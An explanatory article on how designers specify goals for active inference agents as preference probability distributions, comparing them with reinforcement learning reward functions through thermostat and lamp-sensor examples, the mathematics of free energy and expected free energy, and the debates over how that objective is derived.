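# Specifying goals for agents that minimize prediction error instead of maximizing reward

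## Prediction, surprise and reward as ways to drive an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its designer usually specifies its goal as a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action and learns to maximize over time. Another line of research, which came out of neuroscience, uses no reward. Its agents have a probability model of what they will observe, and they act to make their observations fit the model. The best-developed design of this kind is active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues at University College London have worked on since the 2000s. An active inference agent acts to bring about observations that its model treats as likely, so a designer specifies a goal by giving the desired observations a high probability.

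### A room at 21 degrees

Suppose an office should stay at 21 °C. One way to build the controller is reinforcement learning, which means learning to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) takes this definition from the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Training produces the map from situations to actions, called the policy. The designer writes the reward function, the rule that assigns a number to what happens.

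*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) includes this task in a collection of 6,000 simulated buildings for testing reinforcement learners. At each time step, the reward is minus the squared gap between the room's temperature and the target. If the target is 21, and we ignore the scaling constants and an optional penalty for energy use, the reward is 0 at 21, −1 at 20 and −16 at 17. The controller learns how to reach 21 by trying settings of the air supply, and training shifts it toward the settings that earned more reward.

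An active inference controller for the same room uses a probability distribution over thermometer readings instead of such a score. In *Active Inference for Energy Control and Planning in Smart Buildings and Communities*, Nazemi, Jafari and Matta (2025) choose a target temperature and assign more probability to readings nearer the target. This distribution is the preference prior, a prior being a probability distribution that an agent holds before an observation comes in. To get a room at 21 degrees, the designer centers this distribution on 21.

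Boik, Esterhuysen and colleagues (2025), in *EcoNet*, simulate such a controller, a thermostat that can heat, cool or switch off. The householder sets targets of 18 °C for an occupied room and 16 °C for an empty one, which enter the agent as preferences. A simple thermal model computes the next room temperature from the current one, the outdoor temperature, the thermostat setting and the size of the heating system. The agent uses this model to forecast room temperatures under each possible sequence of settings, and it favors sequences whose forecasts are close to the targets. Over a simulated day, the gaps between room and target temperatures added up to 22 degrees, compared with 64 for a house with no heating or cooling. The researchers had deliberately made the heating system too weak to reduce the gaps further. When the agent started without a thermal model, it took about 40 simulated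 days to learn one that worked as well. The study is a proof of concept on synthetic data, and every author has employment or contract ties to VERSES, the company that funded it.

So the designer writes the number 21 into both controllers, as part of a rule that scores outcomes in the first and as part of a distribution over outcomes in the second. Sajid and colleagues add that reinforcement learning treats reward as a special signal, whereas an active inference agent can have preferences over any observation, including a reward signal.

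Either designer can misspecify the goal, which means writing a goal into the agent that differs from the one they intended. For example, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, describes a reinforcement learner whose reward penalizes only the squared deviation from 22 °C. Because this reward ignores air quality, a stuffy room at exactly 22 °C would earn a perfect score. The engineers therefore added separate logic that overrides any action that would drive carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million.

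Sajid and colleagues raise a similar worry about thermostats, asking whether a controller should earn reward for turning on the heating only in winter. They argue that active inference avoids this problem because it replaces the reward function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes, and because an agent can learn those beliefs from experience. Replacing the reward function does not by itself solve the problem, since a designer who leaves carbon dioxide out of a reward function can just as easily leave it out of a preference prior. Learned preferences might help, but the result would then depend on what the agent learns to prefer.

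### Surprise and free energy

The mathematics of prediction-driven agents starts from the generative model. This is the agent's probability model of how hidden states of the world change and produce observations. A hidden state is anything that matters but that the agent cannot read off directly, such as whether someone has left a window open. For one moment in time, the model is a joint probability that splits into two factors:

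P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s)

Here o is the observation and s is the hidden state. P(s) is the prior probability of the state, and the likelihood P(o | s) is the probability of the observation if that state holds.

Suppose a thermometer has two readings, "cold" and "about 21", and the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the window being open. The probability of a cold reading is 0.9 if the window is open and 0.1 if it is shut, so the overall probability of a cold reading is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The probability of "about 21" is then 0.82.

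Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation, −ln P(o). An observation that the model treats as certain has a surprise of 0. In the example, "about 21" has a surprise of −ln 0.82 = 0.20, and "cold" has a surprise of −ln 0.18 = 1.71. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, prefer "surprisal" because "surprise" misleadingly suggests a feeling. The quantity measures how atypical an observation is under a given model, so the same observation can have low surprise for one agent and high for another.

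To compute surprise exactly, an agent must add up probabilities over every hidden state that could have produced the observation. With a single window there are two terms. A realistic model has far too many, so the agent works with an approximation. It keeps a belief Q(s), meaning a probability distribution over hidden states, and measures how far this belief is from the correct one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

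D[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(s)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping Q and P generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

Variational free energy adds this divergence to the surprise:

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

P(s | o) is the correct belief about the hidden state after the observation. Since the divergence is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise, which is why textbooks call it an upper bound. This formula contains the two quantities that the agent could not compute, but F also equals Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(o, s)], which requires only the belief and the generative model, both of which the agent has.

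### Revising the belief or changing the world

The thermometer now reads "cold". If the agent still assigns probability 0.1 to the window being open, its free energy is 2.08. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability is 0.5, since a cold reading is equally likely to have come from an open window or a shut one. Once the agent adopts that belief, the divergence falls to zero and free energy drops to 1.71, which is the surprise of a cold reading and the lowest value the agent can reach by changing its belief.

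Perception alone only tightens the bound on surprise. Heating the room can lower surprise itself, which falls to 0.20 when the thermometer returns to "about 21". *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) makes the general point that an agent can change surprise by acting, because its actions affect what it will observe.

An agent can also lower free energy more slowly, by learning. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) lists learning, meaning changes to the parameters of the generative model, alongside perception and action as a way to do this. Learning is awkward for a designer because a thermostat left in a cold room for weeks could learn that cold readings are normal. Its surprise would then fall without the heating ever coming on.

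A prediction works as a goal when the agent's actions can change the observation and the prediction stays fixed, like the temperature set on a thermostat. A prediction that evidence can overturn is an ordinary forecast.

Buckley and colleagues built a simulated agent that shows the change from one to the other. The agent sits on a line near a heat source, and the temperature falls with distance from the source. The designers wrote a desired temperature into the agent's model indirectly, as a law of motion under which temperature drifts toward the desired value by itself. That law is false, because nothing in the actual environment moves unless the agent does.

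The researchers first kept the agent still. When they gave its sensors far more weight than its model, it estimated the local temperature correctly. When they weighted the two equally, the estimate settled between the true temperature and the desired one. They then let the equally weighted agent move from its starting temperature of 20, and it traveled along the line until its sensors read the desired value of 4. Free energy fell once through inference and again through action, as the agent's movement made the false law true of what it sensed.

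In this design, the weights given to the sensors and the model matter as much as the target. An agent that weights its sensors too heavily perceives accurately but has little reason to move, while one that weights its model too heavily tends to perceive the world as closer to what the designer wanted than it is.

### Passive predictors, surprise minimizers and planners

People describe several quite different systems as "minimizing prediction error", and the differences decide whether a system has a goal at all.

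A language model in pretraining is a passive predictor. It reads a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and then receives the one that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that word or fragment, which is surprise as defined above. Training can lower surprise only by changing the predictions, because the text already exists and nothing the model outputs during pretraining can alter it (although text that deployed models write can end up in later training data). The training objective therefore doesn't imply that the model pursues predictable text.

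In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) trained a passive predictor and then gave it control over its observations. They used a standard test problem called the mountain car, in which a car in a valley must park near the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to back up the opposite slope first and use the momentum. The researchers first chose a probability distribution over positions and speeds, concentrated on the parking spot, and then altered the forces in the simulation so that the landscape carried the car there. For 16 trials the agent could not act. It only felt the landscape push it away from the spot and return it, and it learned to predict this motion.

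In the second stage, the researchers removed the helpful forces, stopped all learning and let the agent act. Its model still predicted that the car would reach the top of the hill. The motor worked to cancel the difference between predicted and sensed motion, and the car backed up, gathered speed and climbed. The researchers set this destination without ever defining a reward. They chose the distribution and built a training world around it, and the agent learned the goal from its experience there.

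The result also depended on how confident the agent was in its learned expectations. As Friston and colleagues lowered this confidence, the car first rocked back and forth more than it needed to, then wavered at the bottom of the valley, and finally stopped working against gravity.

The mountain car and Buckley's temperature seeker both reduce the surprise of their current sensory input, and in both the goal is built into the model of how the world behaves. This design raises the dark-room problem, the objection that an agent which only minimizes surprise should find a dark, unchanging place and stay there.

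Most recent active inference agents are planners that use a generative model to make forecasts and a separate preference prior to judge them. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) observes that a generative model contains no concept of a preference or a goal until somebody biases it with goal-directed expectations. A planner scores each policy by its expected free energy, which combines the distance from preferred outcomes with the uncertainty that the policy would leave or resolve. A policy here is a sequence of actions, whereas in reinforcement learning it is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In EcoNet, each agent chose among three actions at each of six two-hour steps, so it had 3⁶ = 729 policies to score before every move.

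Because of this separation, a planner can correctly forecast that the bedroom will be at 14 degrees by morning if the heating stays off, and still prefer 18. Unlike Buckley's agent, it doesn't have to skew its estimate of the present temperature toward the target.

### From Friston's early papers to planning agents

Buckley and colleagues trace one root of these ideas to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist who proposed that perception infers the causes of sensations and who also introduced free energy in thermodynamics. Another root is machine learning, where Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained neural networks with a quantity resembling free energy and named one family of them Helmholtz machines. Some authors prefer to start from twentieth-century cybernetics, which studied feedback and how organisms keep their internal conditions steady.

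Friston's papers of the 2000s developed this material into a theory of the brain, and then of living things more broadly. They extended free energy from perception to action, so that one quantity governed both. The mountain-car paper of 2009 used this extension to question whether a theory of behavior needs reward at all. Two years later, *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* contrasted the free energy principle, under which an agent minimizes the surprise of its sensory states, with reinforcement learning, in which it maximizes expected reward.

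These early agents operated in continuous time, and equations of motion described both the world and the agent's model of it. Decisions among a few distinct options fit that format badly. In 2012 *What is value* recast Markov decision processes, the step-by-step decision problems that underlie most reinforcement learning, by replacing their cost functions with prior beliefs. In *Active inference and learning*, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016) described behavior as optimizing expected free energy, which has a pragmatic part for reaching preferred outcomes and an epistemic part for gaining information. By the time Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) collected the mathematics of the discrete version in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, researchers had used that version to simulate reading, eye movements and addictive choices, and to play the video game Doom.

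The modern form of such an agent is compact enough for ordinary engineering. *One Agent per Zone* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) specifies an agent with three components: a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state; a transition model, which gives the probability of the next state after each action; and a preference distribution over the outcomes to seek. In the study, 15 of these agents each controlled one zone of a simulated three-floor office, and all of them ran on one Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Over five simulated years of weather new to the agents, they had the lowest average peak power demand of the nine controllers tested, but they used roughly 10 percent more energy than a simple reactive rule that kept people about as comfortable.

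### The principle and the recipe

The free energy principle and active inference are often mentioned together, but they need different kinds of evidence. The free energy principle is the thesis that any system that organizes itself, persists over time and keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings can be described as minimizing variational free energy. For a designer, active inference is a way of building agents, but the term is used loosely. Da Costa and colleagues use it for both a principle, which they derive from assumptions about living systems, and a process theory, a hypothesis about the computations by which brains might carry out that principle. Leventov and plex, in *Free Energy Principle*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry, likewise treat active inference as both an explanatory theory and an agent architecture that rivals reinforcement learning.

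A working thermostat is not evidence that cells or societies minimize free energy. Even if the free energy principle were true, that would not show that agents built using active inference do what their designers want. One successful agent is also weak evidence that the next will succeed, because active inference leaves much of the design open. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) calls it a set of axioms for constructing models rather than a single model of a process.

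The biological thesis also takes for granted the expectations that a designer has to supply. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* holds that an organism does not have to learn which states are surprising, because the kind of organism it is determines them. A fish out of water, for example, is in a surprising state. Buckley and colleagues spell out the accompanying assumption that an organism's built-in expectations favor its survival, perhaps because evolution shaped them. A thermostat did not evolve, so someone has to decide which readings should count as surprising.

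To get the intended behavior from an agent that minimizes prediction error, a designer must specify more than that objective. For the 15 office agents, Kasnesis and colleagues chose a comfort band and relaxed it by 4 °C for unoccupied zones. They added a penalty for heating and cooling effort, and they set by hand the weights on building congestion, on information gain and on thermostat settings that are too close together. They also added an ordinary safety rule that takes over whenever a zone is more than 2 °C outside its band, and this rule made about 4.4 percent of the decisions. Some of these additions are preferences in the formal sense, while others are not part of the theory.

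Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that someone generally has to specify the preference distribution in advance, because most active inference agents cannot learn what they should do. They write that how to specify it has received "hardly any attention".

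## Writing a goal as a probability distribution

The preference distribution is one of a few tables that make up a discrete active inference agent. In a discrete agent, time advances in steps and the states, observations and actions form finite lists. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* uses the customary letters for these tables: A for the likelihood, B for the transitions between states, C for the preferences and D for the agent's belief about its starting state.

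Take a room that is either warm or cold. The agent has no thermometer and sees only the lamp on a cheap comfort sensor. The lamp lights 80 percent of the time in a warm room and 30 percent of the time in a cold one. The likelihood matrix A has a column for each state, and the column lists the probability of each observation in that state:

| | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Lamp dark | 0.2 | 0.7 |

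B holds one matrix for each action. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the room will be warm at the next step with probability 0.9 if the agent heats it and 0.2 if it doesn't, whether or not the room is warm now. Let C, the preference prior, give a probability of 0.7 to a lit lamp and 0.3 to a dark one.

### From the tables to an action

At each step, the agent first revises its belief about the present state by lowering variational free energy. Then, for each policy, it uses B to forecast the coming states and A to predict observations from those states. If the agent heats the room, the lamp should light with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If it leaves the heater off, the probability is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40.

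The agent compares each forecast with C and gives the policy a score, its expected free energy G. Lower scores are better. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

Q(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′))

Here π is the policy in question, and the sum runs over all the policies under consideration. A policy that scores 1 lower than another is about 2.7 times as probable. Da Costa and colleagues describe an extension that multiplies every score by a precision parameter before the softmax. Raising the precision concentrates the probability on the best policy. Torresan and colleagues' agents also lower the probability of policies that fit badly with what the agent has observed so far.

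The agent still has to pick a single action. In both papers, it adds up, for each action, the probabilities of the policies that take that action next, and it chooses the action with the largest total. Suppose the most probable policy, at 40 percent, begins with the heater off, while two others, at 30 percent each, begin with heating. The agent heats the room because heating totals 60 percent. It then observes the lamp and starts again.

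### What goes into the score

Torresan and colleagues write the expected free energy of a policy at one future step in a form that amounts to this:

G(π) = risk + ambiguity − expected information gain

Risk is the KL divergence D[Q(s | π) ‖ P\*(s)] between the agent's forecast of states under policy π and the preference prior P\*. Minimizing risk steers the agent toward policies whose forecast states match the preferred ones.

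Ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations in the forecast states, where entropy means average surprise. A state that always produces the same observation has zero entropy. This term steers the agent toward states where its senses are informative. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in the dark.

Expected information gain measures how much the agent expects to revise its estimates of A and B. Because the formula subtracts this term, the agent favors actions whose consequences it does not yet know. Once the agent has learned both matrices, the term is zero.

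Information about the hidden state is a separate matter. When the preferences concern observations, it is already part of the first two terms, because

risk over observations + ambiguity = −(expected information about the state) − E[ln P\*(o)]

where E is an average over the forecast observations. A designer who subtracted information about the state again would count it twice.

If the agent in the example already knows A and B, the scores come out as follows:

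| | Heat | Leave off |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability of a lit lamp | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Risk over observations | 0.006 | 0.192 |
| Ambiguity | 0.511 | 0.589 |
| Expected free energy | 0.518 | 0.781 |
| Probability of the policy | 57% | 43% |

More than a quarter of heating's advantage comes from ambiguity. The lamp is slightly more predictable in a warm room, so the agent has a reason to heat that is unrelated to what the designer asked for.

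A plan that guaranteed a warm room would score 0.526, slightly worse than the plan that leaves a 10 percent chance of cold. The lamp would be lit 80 percent of the time in a room that is always warm, but the preference prior specifies 70 percent. Risk measures a mismatch, so it rises when an outcome becomes either more or less common than the designer specified.

### Observations or hidden states

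A designer can attach preferences to observations, such as a lit lamp, or to hidden states, such as a warm room. Preferences over states are closer to what people usually want, since a householder cares about the room being warm. However, the agent judges whether it has satisfied them by its own beliefs about the state, which depend on its model. Torresan and colleagues point out that lowering risk brings an agent to its goal only to the extent that those beliefs reflect the environment.

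Da Costa and colleagues recommend preferences over outcomes when the generative model is unknown or when the agent is still adding states. A designer can't state a preference for a warm room before the model has a state that means "warm". The same difficulty arises when a neural network learns the states, because its internal variables may mix several features of the world, and a designer would struggle to say which values are good.

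The choice can change what the agent does even when the two sets of preferences agree. In the example, a preferred probability of 0.8 for a warm room implies a preferred probability of 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.7 for a lit lamp, which is the preference already in C. If the designer writes the goal over states, heating scores 0.548 and leaving the heater off scores 1.421, so the probability of heating rises from 57 to 71 percent.

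In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prove that when the two sets of preferences agree in this way, the score defined over states is never smaller than the score defined over observations. They leave open whether agents that minimize one behave differently from agents that minimize the other. In this small case, the ranking stays the same but the strength of the preference changes.

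### How sharp, and for which moment

Torresan and colleagues distinguish hard goals from soft ones. A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on one state. A soft goal spreads it over two or more states, for example by giving more probability to grid squares nearer the destination.

Sharpness also determines how much the goal counts relative to the rest of the score. Concentrating the preference prior generally widens the differences in risk between plans but leaves ambiguity and information gain unchanged, so a sharper goal makes the agent less willing to give up progress for information. Da Costa and colleagues write that expected free energy specifies the optimal balance between seeking goals and seeking novelty, given the agent's preferences. The formula does not determine how sharp those preferences should be, so the designer has to choose.

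The designer must also decide when the preferences apply. Da Costa and colleagues usually compare forecast and preferred states at the last step of a policy. Torresan and colleagues add up the scores of all future steps, so an agent with one fixed distribution is penalized for every step it spends away from its goal and favors policies that reach the goal sooner.

Alternatively, the designer can write a different distribution for each step. This suits a heating schedule, where the preferred temperature at seven in the morning differs from the one at midnight. Torresan and colleagues call this goal shaping when the distributions mark out a route of intermediate goals. The designer must already know the route, however, which is often unrealistic in a complicated environment. When researchers take the preferences from an existing task's reward signal, these choices depend on the design of that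 reward.

### Probabilities near zero

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning. To rule out an outcome, the designer gives it a preferred probability close to zero. Because the risk term includes the negative logarithm of that probability, risk is high for any policy likely to produce the outcome.

Suppose a heating plan has a 1 in 10 chance of setting off a smoke alarm, and the preference prior gives the alarm a probability of p. The alarm contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1 / p) to the plan's risk. This comes to 0.46 if p is one in a thousand, 1.15 if it is one in a million and 2.53 if it is one in a trillion. As p approaches zero, this contribution grows without limit. If the other plans are safe and have finite scores, the designer can make the dangerous plan as improbable as they like by choosing a small enough p.

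But the penalty grows slowly as p shrinks. Each thousandfold cut in p adds only 0.69 to this plan's score, and adds less for plans where an accident is rarer. If p is one in a million, a plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the alarm gets a penalty of only 0.007, which a little extra information could easily outweigh. For that penalty to reach 1, p would have to be about 10⁻⁴³⁷. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't represent a number that small, although a program could store its logarithm instead.

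An exact zero would prohibit the alarm completely, since any plan with some chance of triggering it would have an infinite score. The standard mathematics excludes zeros, because the distributions that Da Costa and colleagues use for discrete agents give every outcome a strictly positive probability. Zeros would also cause trouble with noisy sensors. In the lamp example, every plan carries some chance of a dark lamp, so if the designer set the preferred probability of that outcome to zero, every score would be infinite and the agent could not rank its plans.

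Strong penalties also allow a shortcut that Da Costa and colleagues describe. The agent stops evaluating a policy once its score is much higher than the best policy's, and gives it an arbitrarily low probability. They compare this to people who abandon a line of planning when they come across a large loss. Because the agent only compares policies with one another, it still chooses one even if they all lead to the alarm. The penalty also applies only to alarms that the agent forecasts, so the agent doesn't penalize a policy that it wrongly predicts will be safe.

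### Goals that no state can produce

Suppose the designer decides that 70 percent is too modest and asks for the lamp to light 95 percent of the time. If the room is warm with probability p, the lamp lights with probability

0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

This is 0.3 when the room is certainly cold and 0.8 when it is certainly warm, so no mixture of the two states reaches 0.95. Solving the equation for p gives 1.3 for the warm state and −0.3 for the cold state, which are not valid probabilities. The agent cannot meet this goal exactly, however well it controls the heating.

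Champion and colleagues prove the general result. They assume that the preferred future obeys the same likelihood as the real one, so an agent that wants certain states also wants the observations those states produce. Multiplying the preferences over states by A then gives the preferences over observations. Preferences over observations have a counterpart over states only if they are a mixture of the columns of A, with weights that are positive or zero and add up to 1.

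In the paper's example, one state produces a certain observation 60 percent of the time and the other state produces it 40 percent of the time. A designer who wants that observation 80 percent of the time would need state preferences of 2 and −1, which cannot be probabilities. A noisier sensor narrows the range of compatible goals. The restriction disappears only when each state always produces its own unique observation.

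An agent with an incompatible goal can still function. With the preferred probability of a lit lamp set to 0.95, heating scores 0.737 and leaving the heater off scores 1.734, so the agent heats with 73 percent probability. Even a guaranteed warm room would leave a risk of 0.14 that no plan could remove. Champion and colleagues accept that agents can plan coherently with preferences over observations alone or over states alone. The conflict arises when a designer uses both in one agent or relies on a formula that converts one into the other.

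If the states have clear meanings, the simplest precaution is to write preferences over states and calculate the preferences over observations from them. If they don't, the designer has to check the preferences against the likelihood, A. This is harder when the agent learns A from experience, because the range of compatible goals shifts as the agent's estimate of A changes. Champion and colleagues also ask whether preferences that an agent learns for itself would be compatible, but they don't answer the question.

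They found a more serious problem in some older derivations, which assume that the preferences leave two things unchanged: the likelihood, and the agent's belief about the state after an observation. If both assumptions hold, Bayes' rule gives

P(o | s) P(s) / P(o) = P(o | s) P\*(s) / P\*(o)

The likelihood cancels, so P(s) has to equal P\*(s). The agent's prior belief about the room must be the same as its preference, so an agent that wants a warm room has to expect one. Champion and colleagues say that more recent presentations of the theory avoid this requirement.

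### Where expected free energy comes from

Nothing so far explains why an agent should minimize this particular score. Active inference defines the agent's prior belief about its policies in terms of expected free energy, which Torresan and colleagues call a key move. The usual justification is an argument by contradiction, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) set out in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* before criticizing it. An agent that minimizes free energy has beliefs about which policies it will follow. If it expected to follow policies that failed to minimize free energy, it would act on that expectation and so would not be minimizing free energy, which contradicts the premise. It must therefore expect to choose policies that minimize free energy in the future. Since it has not yet seen the future observations, it averages over its forecast of them.

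Millidge and colleagues object that this argument requires a definition of the free energy of a future moment, and that expected free energy is not the natural candidate. They look for a formula that keeps two properties of variational free energy: it should measure the divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and its model, and it should be an upper bound on surprise. They call the formula that meets both conditions the free energy of the future. The two quantities are almost the same:

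Free energy of the future = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln P̃(o, s)]

Expected free energy = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P̃(o, s)]

P̃ is a version of the generative model that the designer has biased toward the preferred observations. The two lines differ in their first term. The free energy of the future uses the belief the agent would hold after seeing the observation, while expected free energy uses the forecast it makes beforehand. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the expected information gain about the hidden state. If a plan is expected to yield 0.3 units of information, its expected free energy is 0.3 lower than its free energy of the future.

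This small difference removes one of the main arguments for active inference. Reinforcement learning researchers have often added an exploration bonus to an existing objective, whereas in active inference exploration seemed to follow from minimizing free energy. Millidge and colleagues show that an agent that minimized the free energy of the future would pursue its preferred observations while exploring as little as possible. They argue that the information-seeking part of expected free energy is there "by construction".

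They do not object to using expected free energy, but they propose an alternative that also rewards information about the hidden state. This alternative measures the divergence between the future that the agent predicts and the one it desires. Compared with expected free energy, it subtracts the ambiguity term, so it would not penalize the agent for entering states with noisy observations. Their analysis covers agents that plan in discrete time, and they acknowledge that a continuous-time treatment might supply the missing derivation.

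*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Kenny finds that the usual formula for expected free energy is not the expected value of a variational free energy, and that deriving it takes two approximations. One assumes that an observation leaves the agent's belief about the state unchanged. Together they make states and observations statistically independent, so observations carry no information about states, even though the formula favors actions that gather such information. Kenny replaces expected free energy with a single KL divergence that covers both perception and action. Standard algorithms are guaranteed to lower this divergence at every update, and he notes that expected free energy has no such guarantee.

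Supporters of the formula have tried to derive it from physics. Da Costa and colleagues start from a system that settles into a steady state, a stable distribution over its possible conditions, and treat that distribution as the system's preferences. They derive a quantity that matches expected free energy except for a factor β multiplying the ambiguity, so the two are equal when β is 1. The derivation assumes that the system eventually reaches its preferred distribution. That may describe an organism that has already survived, but a designer can easily specify a preference that the agent will never reach, such as a lamp that lights 95 percent of the time.

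*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) starts instead from the paths that a system is most likely to take, and presents expected free energy as a fairly universal objective for selecting them. Champion and colleagues examined the conditions this approach requires. The different versions of expected free energy coincide when random fluctuations are vanishingly small. For a discrete agent, this means that each state always produces its own observation. There is then no ambiguity, so the ambiguity term is redundant, but the theory's supporters keep it in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. The derivation therefore does not cover the lamp, or any other sensor noisy enough for the ambiguity term to matter.

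Champion and colleagues also tried to derive four published formulations from a single definition. Two of them add risk and ambiguity, with risk measured over states in one and over observations in the other. The third rewards information gain and preferred observations, and the fourth rewards preferred outcomes while keeping a wide variety of states within reach. They could recover all four from risk over observations if the preferences satisfied the compatibility constraint, but nobody has yet rigorously justified that starting point. Risk over states can be justified by assuming that the agent's forecast will match its preferences at some future time, but only two of the formulations follow from it. Designers who write preferences over observations, often because they have no practical alternative, are therefore using a definition that lacks a rigorous justification.

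More recent work derives expected free energy from variational free energy by changing the agent's model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) multiplies the generative model by a preference prior and several "epistemic priors", extra factors that favor informative plans. Minimizing ordinary variational free energy in this enlarged model amounts to minimizing expected free energy plus a complexity term. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that learn several sets of parameters, and adds a correction because the unmodified objective rewards an agent for choosing its actions at random. These results put planning and perception under one objective, which is useful for building agents. They do not answer the complaint of Millidge and colleagues, because the researchers chose the epistemic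 priors specifically to produce expected free energy.

The dispute matters to anyone who hopes that the free energy principle will supply an agent's goal. The principle leaves the preferences to the designer, and it also does not settle how the agent should weigh a lit lamp against learning more about the room. Kenny writes that it "does not commit to a precise definition of this objective function", so two designers who accept the principle could build one agent that explores and another that avoids exploring. An active inference agent's curiosity or caution comes from the formula and preferences that its designers chose, and anyone who changes either will have to test the agent again.

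## Whether a preference prior is a reward function under another name

The designers of an active inference agent choose its preferences, much as the designers of a reinforcement learner choose its reward. Yet the founders of active inference presented it as a way to do without reward. In the mountain-car paper, Friston and colleagues wrote that "we do not need to invoke the notion of reward, value or utility". They stressed that the agent still behaved as reinforcement learning would have trained it to.

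Friston, Spyridon Samothrakis and Read Montague subtitled a 2012 paper "Optimal control without cost functions", where a cost is a negative reward. In the same year, *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* gave a practical reason to replace costs with prior beliefs. It argued that a real agent has to infer hidden states, so it can't know how its actions affect them and must choose actions by some function of what it observes. Active inference uses variational free energy as that function. As recently as 2026, *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* described active inference as needing no explicit reward function, and encoded the agent's goals as a prior over future observations.

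The claim that a preference prior replaces a reward function could mean that the agent no longer needs anything like a reward function, or that the prior does the same job. The mathematics mostly supports the second reading.

### Converting rewards into preferences

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, turn a reward function R into a preference prior with this formula:

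P\*(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′))

The sum runs over all states and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The positive number β sets how strongly the agent favors high rewards. When β is 1, each extra unit of reward makes a state about 2.7 times as probable under the prior. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the prior unchanged, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

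The formula can also be reversed to convert a preferred probability into a reward, which is the logarithm of the probability divided by β, up to a constant. In the lamp example, the designer gave a lit lamp a probability of 0.7 and a dark one 0.3, so if β is 1, the reward for a lit lamp is 0.85 higher than for a dark one. The conversion fails only for outcomes with a preferred probability of zero, which would need a reward of minus infinity.

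The two ways of writing a temperature goal are closely related. If the reward is minus the squared gap between the room temperature and 21 °C, the formula produces a bell curve centered on 21 °C, with a standard deviation of one degree when β is 0.5. A designer who specifies that curve supplies the same information as one who specifies the squared penalty and β. Researchers who test active inference agents on reinforcement learning tasks often skip this conversion and, as Torresan and colleagues note, treat the reward signal as the observation the agent desires.

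### Why the agent gambles

Two agents with the same preference prior can choose differently if their objectives differ. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, distinguish two objectives. An agent with an evidence objective maximizes the average log probability that the prior gives to its forecast outcomes. This is the same as maximizing expected reward, with log probability as the reward. An agent with a divergence objective tries to make its whole distribution of forecast outcomes match the prior. The risk term in expected free energy is a divergence objective.

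Suppose there are three outcomes, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the agent always sees which one occurs. When β is 1, the preferred probabilities are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The agent can take a sure reward of 1 or an even gamble between 0 and 2.

| | Sure reward of 1 | Even gamble between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 |
| Expected surprise under the prior | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Entropy of the outcome | 0 | 0.69 |
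| Risk | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Risk is the expected surprise minus the entropy. A reward maximizer is indifferent between the two plans, but an agent that minimizes risk takes the gamble, because the gamble's outcomes are more varied and so better match the spread in the prior.

Matching can also lower the agent's reward. A sure reward of 2 has a risk of 0.41, while a lottery that gives 0, 1 or 2 with exactly the preferred probabilities has a risk of zero. The agent therefore chooses the lottery, although the lottery's expected reward is only 1.58. It would also choose the lottery over a sure 0 or 1. No reward function over these three outcomes could produce all of these choices, because a lottery's expected reward can't exceed the reward of its best prize.

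Millidge and colleagues show the same contrast with a preference that has two humps, one taller than the other. The agent with the evidence objective concentrated its entire forecast in a narrow spike at the taller hump, while the other agent reproduced both humps almost perfectly. They connect the second agent's behavior to probability matching, which psychologists have observed in people. When one option gives a reward 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, people often choose the worse option about 10 percent of the time, although always choosing the better one would bring more reward. They suggest that these people may be minimizing a divergence, and that the extra exploration may be worthwhile when the environment keeps changing.

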